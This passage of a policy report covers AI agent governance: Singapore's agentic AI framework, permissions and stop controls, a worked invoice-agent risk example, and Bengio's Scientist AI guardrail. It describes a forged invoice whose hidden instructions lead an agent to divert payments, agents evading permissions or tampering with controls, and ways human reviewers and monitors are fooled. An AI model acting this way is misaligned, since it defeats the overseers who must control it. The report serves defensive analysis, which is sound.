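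Opponents worry most about China. Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that his government would encourage superintelligence. His argument holds only if the winner controls what it built, which the bill's supporters doubt. A more careful objection, which Casar acknowledges hearing from some people in the technology industry, is that a mandatory American pause makes little sense without an international agreement. The bill would make such agreements a goal of US policy and use export controls to slow other countries down, but the pause would begin immediately and a treaty could take years.

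A long American pause could also weaken defenses against cyberattacks. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed models at finding software flaws. If foreign developers kept releasing better open-weight models while American companies paused, attackers could eventually have tools as good as those of American hospitals and banks. The department could reduce this risk by exempting supervised defensive work from the pause.

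Some people who share the sponsors' fears want something less drastic. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Congress could, for example, first pass and properly fund something like S. 2938, then use its tests to write a definition that a court could apply. However, the department's recommendations would be of little use if superintelligence arrived within the 360 days it has to make them.

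### Status of the laws and bills

Congress has enacted none of the federal proposals. Hawley's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day he introduced it and had seen no further action by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The same Energy Department testing programme could also become law through a wider AI proposal from Sen. Blackburn's office. The Great American AI Act was a discussion draft, which members of Congress circulate for comment before they formally introduce a bill.

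The Associated Press reported that the superintelligence ban was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Its sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if the party won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. Bills that the old Congress has not passed lapse when the new one begins on 3 January 2027, so Sanders, Casar, Hawley and Blumenthal would have to introduce any of their bills not passed by then again. A president who wants to encourage superintelligence could still veto the ban, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

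For now, binding rules on frontier models come mainly from the states. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 under which developers can voluntarily share models with the government before release. The House draft also includes a section on the "federalization" of state laws on model development. If Congress passed the draft in that form, it could replace SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so a start-up with little revenue and a very large model could have fewer duties than it has in California today.

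## Limiting what a capable system may do: Singapore's agent framework and Scientist AI

Most of the laws and bills in the last two sections start from how capable a model is. Two other proposals allow a model to be capable but restrict what it can do. Under Singapore's framework for AI agents, companies should decide before deploying an agent which actions it can take and how much it can decide for itself. Scientist AI, which Bengio proposed in 2025, is a design for a system that understands a great deal but has no goals of its own, so it answers questions instead of acting. Companies can already follow most of Singapore's advice, while Scientist AI depends on research that may not succeed.

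### Singapore's framework

The framework comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the digital ministry, announced it at the World Economic Forum in January. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

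IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. The agent's autonomy depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. A coding agent that can browse the web and change files, but needs approval at each step, has a large action-space and little autonomy. One that can search any file to diagnose a fault, but can't change anything, has more autonomy and a smaller action-space.

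The action-space is the part of Bengio's scope of action that a deployer controls directly. It leaves out society's defences.

IMDA asks organisations to assess how bad a mistake would be and how likely it is. Access to outside systems raises both, because an agent with such access can do more damage and is more exposed to hidden instructions. A mistake is also worse if it can't be reversed. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled for the wrong day, but it can't take back an email to a customer. For some tasks, IMDA suggests using an ordinary program with fixed steps instead of an agent.

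Once a company has chosen a task, IMDA prefers limits that software enforces over limits written into the agent's instructions. A model may misread or fail to follow an instruction never to use a tool, but an access control blocks the tool either way. IMDA also advises that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

Dayos, a business software company, describes in the framework how it applied this approach to its own IT support. It scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, such as security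 changes. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that an agent can be useful without permission to do the most dangerous work.

### Least privilege, interruptibility and human oversight

A companion report to the Singapore Consensus sets out ten principles for managing agents, three of which relate most directly to scope of action.

Least privilege, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend, limits an agent to the access its task requires. In computer security, an administrator might set an employee's permissions once and leave them unchanged for years. The companion report recommends that an agent's permissions change with its task and that any increase require explicit authorisation. For example, an agent that needs to read a contract should lose access to it when it finishes.

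Isolation is a second barrier in case the permissions fail. The companion report cites Anthropic's argument that isolation has to cover both files and the network. Blocking network connections prevents an agent from sending away the files it can read, and blocking changes to system files makes it harder for the agent to remove its own restrictions. An agent with only one of these restrictions may be able to use the access it still has to get around that restriction.

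Interruptibility means that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse what an agent does, and that the agent can't tamper with the controls they use to do it. Those controls therefore have to run outside the agent. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA advises putting the off switch in a separate layer of infrastructure that the agent can't reach.

Stopping an agent completely is often a crude response. The companion report describes a "containment ladder" from IBM, on which operators first slow an agent's use of tools, then cut it off from sensitive resources, and shut it down permanently only in critical cases. It also describes a Google Cloud proposal to bundle related actions so that people can undo them together. If an agent has updated twelve linked records, reversing only seven could leave the database worse off than before.

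A stop mechanism also has to be precise enough to carry out the decision behind it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July. Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may start again.

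The third principle, human oversight, is about where people should make decisions when an agent takes too many actions for anyone to approve them all. People can approve particular actions beforehand, watch the agent as it works, review actions in batches or use other AI systems to help. The companion report recommends choosing among these based on how risky and reversible each action is, and relaxing approvals only after an agent has proved reliable.

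### An agent that pays invoices

The payment agent from the background section shows how these principles work together. Suppose the firm has 60 suppliers and receives about 40 invoices a day, worth $12,000 in total. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The agent needs to read the invoices, compare them with the firm's orders and pay the ones that match.

| Permission | Can the firm reverse a mistake? | When a person must approve |
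|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and orders | Nothing to reverse, unless the agent passes the information on | Never |
| Record invoices in the accounts | Yes | Never, but someone checks a sample each week |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | Always, after calling the supplier on a known number |
| Email suppliers | No | For anything except standard messages |
| Pay suppliers | Rarely | For payments over $1,000 or unusual for that supplier |

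IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval. It also describes a lighter arrangement, the one in the table, in which people approve only payments above a set amount. The firm could make some payments reversible by holding them for a day. That would slightly delay payment to honest suppliers but give someone time to cancel a mistaken one.

To work out the worst possible loss, suppose the firm sets up the agent carelessly and lets it use all five permissions without approval. The payment system limits the agent's payments to $20,000 a day in total and $4,000 a week to any one supplier. Someone compares the bank statement with the invoices every Friday. The agent follows instructions hidden in a forged invoice.

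The agent can replace the suppliers' bank details with the attacker's and then pay up to the daily limit until Friday:

$20,000 × 5 days = $100,000.

The limit of $4,000 per supplier doesn't help, because the agent can send money to the attacker under 25 different suppliers' names.

Suppose the firm removes only the permission to change bank details. The agent can still pay out $100,000 by mistake, but all of it goes to real suppliers, and the honest ones will return it. If no more than one supplier is dishonest, the firm can permanently lose at most $4,000.

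| Change to the careless setup | Largest permanent loss in a week |
|---|---|
| None | $100,000 |
| Agent can't email suppliers | $100,000 |
| Agent can't change bank details | $4,000 |
| A person must approve payments over $1,000 | $100,000 |
| A person must approve every payment | Nothing if the person catches every bad payment; $100,000 if the person approves everything |
| Someone checks the statement daily | $20,000 |

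Removing the agent's email access doesn't reduce the largest theft, though it closes one route for leaking the firm's records. Requiring approval above $1,000 doesn't reduce it either, because the agent can make many smaller payments. Removing the agent's control of suppliers' bank details cuts the loss by 96% and adds little work. If each supplier changes banks once every five years, a clerk has to make about one phone call a month.

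A firm should therefore look for dangerous combinations of permissions. An agent that can both pay people and decide where their money goes is much more dangerous than one that can do only one of these. Accountants have long divided such duties between employees for the same reason.

The closest real case in IMDA's framework is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that limits which records the agent can use and how much it can transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never sees salaries or bank account numbers, only reference codes, so a hidden instruction can't make it reveal them. These are good controls, although IMDA relies on the company's own description of how well they work.

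### What developers of deployed agents disclose

Do the agents that companies can buy come with controls like these? *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documents for 30 prominent general-purpose agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and tools for automating office work.

| Practice | Agents that document it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
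| Detailed records of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Isolation in a sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Limits on what the agent's tools can do | 8 |
| Defences against hidden instructions | 7 |
| A mode for watching critical actions live | 5 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

Stopping an agent is the most widely documented practice, but some office platforms don't let a customer stop one agent without stopping all of them. Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop option for four agents that can work autonomously.

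The controls also don't reliably increase with autonomy. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, was among the most autonomous in the index. It carried out tasks without pausing for approval, and Perplexity had published no safety evaluation specific to it. In contrast, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive steps such as purchases. HubSpot's office agents require approval by default, but those that start automatically, for example when a record changes, can run without it.

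A developer may have controls that it hasn't documented publicly. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The index also stops at the end of 2025, just before Singapore launched its framework, so it can't show whether the framework has changed anything. But a customer deciding how much access to give an agent has to rely on the same public documents, and 135 of the index's 240 safety entries were blank.

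### Scientist AI

Singapore's approach has a gap that better documentation would not fill. The Singapore Consensus's companion report acknowledges that its controls are for compromised, misused or faulty agents. They do not address an agent that works as its developer built it but pursues the wrong goals. Such an agent might look for a way around its permissions, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio argues that an AI system can cause deliberate harm only if it has both the capability and the intention. He doubts that anyone will stop capability from growing, so he wants to remove the intention. People both understand the world and want things from it, but he thinks developers could build AI that understands the world without wanting anything from it.

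Scientist AI has two parts. One generates theories that could explain what it observes and estimates how probable each one is. The other uses those theories to answer questions, and gives its answers as probabilities. In terms of Aguirre's three properties, the system would have high generality and intelligence but very little autonomy.

Suppose an invoice arrives from a regular supplier with new bank details, and the firm asks how likely it is to lose the money if it pays. The first part might suggest three theories:

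| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of losing the money if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changed banks | 70% | 1% |
| The invoice is forged | 25% | 98% |
| Someone mistyped the account number | 5% | 50% |

The second part multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of a loss and adds the results:

(0.70 × 0.01) + (0.25 × 0.98) + (0.05 × 0.50) = 0.277, or about 28%.

A system that considered only the most probable theory would have estimated a 1% risk and let the payment through. Considering several theories makes the system more cautious when it is unsure what is going on, which is usually when caution is most valuable.

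Bengio would also change how the system learns from text. Today's models learn to continue what people write, and people sometimes lie or fool themselves. He compares this to teaching an actor to imitate people, and would rather train something like a psychologist, who tries to explain why people say what they do. If a job candidate says "I agree with you", the training data would record that the candidate said it, which is true even if the candidate doesn't agree. The system could then consider whether the candidate agrees or just wants the job.

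### A guardrail for other agents

Bengio thinks the most important use of Scientist AI in the short term is to check the actions of agents that people don't trust. The agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause harm, and software blocks it if the probability is above a limit people have set. With a 5% limit, the software would block the payment above, and the firm would ask a clerk to call the supplier.

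Scientist AI is an answer to a problem from the section on weaker overseers. A monitor much less capable than the agent it watches may miss what the agent is doing, but a capable monitor with its own goals might deceive the people who rely on it. Bengio argues that predicting harm requires understanding but not goals, so the monitor could be as capable as the agent without being dangerous in the same way.

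The limit has to be very low if an agent takes many actions. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and the agent takes 1,000 actions a day that are all just below the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm within ten days is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

Most actions would be much safer than this, but the example shows that the guardrail must estimate very small probabilities accurately. That is hard to check, because testers would need tens of thousands of cases to tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000 with much confidence.

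Harm can also build up from steps that look innocent. Bengio points out that a serious attempt to harm humanity would take many coordinated actions over a long period, perhaps by many AI systems. A guardrail that evaluated each action in isolation could approve them all. It would need data on the agent's history and on what other agents are doing, and would have to assess where a sequence of actions is leading.

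The Scientist AI guardrail cannot stop actions it never evaluates, such as those an agent takes through an unmonitored internet connection. The guardrail therefore depends on access controls like those Singapore recommends, which force the agent to act through channels that people monitor.

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. In his talk he presents a design but no test results, and he says it is not obvious that anyone can build a capable system without agency. A convincing test would put the guardrail between a frontier agent and a realistic company network, then measure how many harmful actions it blocks, how much useful work it prevents, and whether it still performs well when the agent tries to fool it. Testers would also have to look for signs that the predictor chooses its answers for their effects, because the argument for trusting it depends on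 its having no goals.

### Useful agents need wide permissions

The obvious objection to Singapore's approach is that an agent with few permissions can't do much. An assistant that organises someone's working life needs access to their email, calendar, files and often their money. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's framework, runs 26 agents across almost all its functions and deliberately gives them as much information as possible. This lets them detect conflicts, such as a marketing campaign planned during an engineering upgrade.

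One response is to divide the work among specialised agents. IMDA points out that each can have its own tools and permissions, whereas a single agent would need all of them. The firm could use one agent to read invoices and another to make payments, and pass only a supplier's reference number and an amount between them. A hidden instruction in an invoice would then reach only the agent that reads invoices, which cannot make payments.

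This works less well if the agents can talk freely. An agent that can persuade another to act for it effectively has the permissions of both, so IMDA recommends structured messages instead of free text. Stability Solutions made a different compromise with its public-facing agent, giving it a separate, carefully chosen set of data and having employees vet what outsiders write before the agent sees it.

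Broad permission to read is often easier to justify than broad permission to act. In the marketing example, most of the benefit came from noticing the clash, and a person could have moved the campaign. But reading can cause harm when the information is sensitive and the agent can send it out.

### Approvals become routine

People who approve the same kind of request all day tend to stop reading the requests. According to the companion report, Anthropic and Perplexity have both identified this as a central weakness of human approval, and Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit it. An attacker could flood a reviewer with harmless requests, or write a summary that makes a harmful request look harmless.

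The best response is to ask for approval less often. In the invoice example, the clerk might see four payments a day instead of 40. IMDA also recommends short, clear requests that explain the risk, and a written justification for high-risk decisions. If the approval system breaks down, IMDA advises blocking the action by default.

IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change what an agent proposes, since a low rate may mean that they are approving everything. It may also mean that the agent makes few bad proposals. Suppose the clerk sees 200 requests in ten weeks and rejects none. If 2% of the requests were bad, a careful clerk who catches 90% of bad requests would have had less than a 3% chance of rejecting none, so the firm should worry that the clerk isn't checking carefully. If only 0.1% were bad, the same careful clerk would have had about an 84% chance of rejecting none.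 The firm usually doesn't know how many requests are bad, but it could test the clerk by planting a few fake invoices and counting how many the clerk catches.

There is some evidence that users keep overseeing agents as they gain experience, but in a different way. According to the companion report, Anthropic found that experienced users of its agents approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agents more often. These users may have sensibly shifted from checking every step to watching for trouble. This approach only works if they notice trouble before the agent does something irreversible, so it suits editing code better than sending money.

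### Answers can also affect the world

Scientist AI would have a smaller scope of action than an agent, but it would still have one, because people would act on its answers and Bengio's 2023 definition includes effects that happen through people. For example, if a bank's customers learned that a trusted system gave the bank a 40% chance of failing, they might withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

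The main reply is that a system's influence is less dangerous if the system has no goals, because it would affect people only as a side effect of trying to be right, rather than choosing answers that get people to further its goals. Even without goals, its prediction that a bank will fail could come true partly because people heard it. Developers could reduce this problem by asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its prediction.

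People could also misuse accurate answers. If someone asked how to make a weapon, a system that honestly explains the world might explain how. Scientist AI would therefore still need limits on who can use it and what they can ask.

It may also be easy to turn the system into an agent. A programmer could write a short loop that queries the model for the action most likely to make money, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats. The combined system would have a goal even though the model itself had none. Bengio expects that Scientist AI could become a building block for safe agents, so he doesn't object to every such combination. But the safety of the combined system would depend on who writes the loop and whether a guardrail checks its actions, and a developer who published the model's weights would lose control of both.

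### Tools tend to become agents

In 2016, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" that systems which only give advice would lose out to systems that act. One reason he gave is that having a person read and carry out every suggestion is slow and expensive, so a company that lets its system act will outcompete one that doesn't. He also argued that agents would become more intelligent, because a system that can choose actions can choose what to study, which experiments to run and how long to think.

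The market has mostly moved as he predicted. Staufer and colleagues found that 24 of their 30 agents first appeared or gained major new abilities to act in 2024 and 2025. Bengio agrees that there is a "huge commercial incentive" to build agents, because replacing many kinds of workers requires a system that can plan over long periods.

Using Scientist AI as a guardrail avoids much of the economic problem, because companies can keep selling agents and add a checker. The checker would add to computing costs, as OpenAI's monitoring of Astra does, and a predictor as capable as the agent could be even more expensive. A bank might pay for that to avoid a bad transfer, but a company selling cheap restaurant-booking agents probably would not.

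The argument about intelligence is harder to answer. If agents learn faster because they can choose what to investigate, a predictor without agency could fall behind the agents it is supposed to check, and Bengio warns that powerful agents will eventually overrun weak monitors. He might reply that the guardrail only has to match the agent at predicting harm, and that it could also learn from experiments run by people or closely supervised agents. Whether that would be enough is an empirical question, and it matters more to the proposal than the commercial question.

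Buyers could change the commercial incentives. In the Agent Index, 25 of the 30 agents had no published internal safety test results, but only five had no documented compliance with security or other business standards, probably because corporate customers routinely ask for proof of compliance before they sign a contract. If they also asked for a list of the agent's permissions, a tested way to stop it, and evidence that an independent checker reviews its riskiest actions, more developers would probably provide them.
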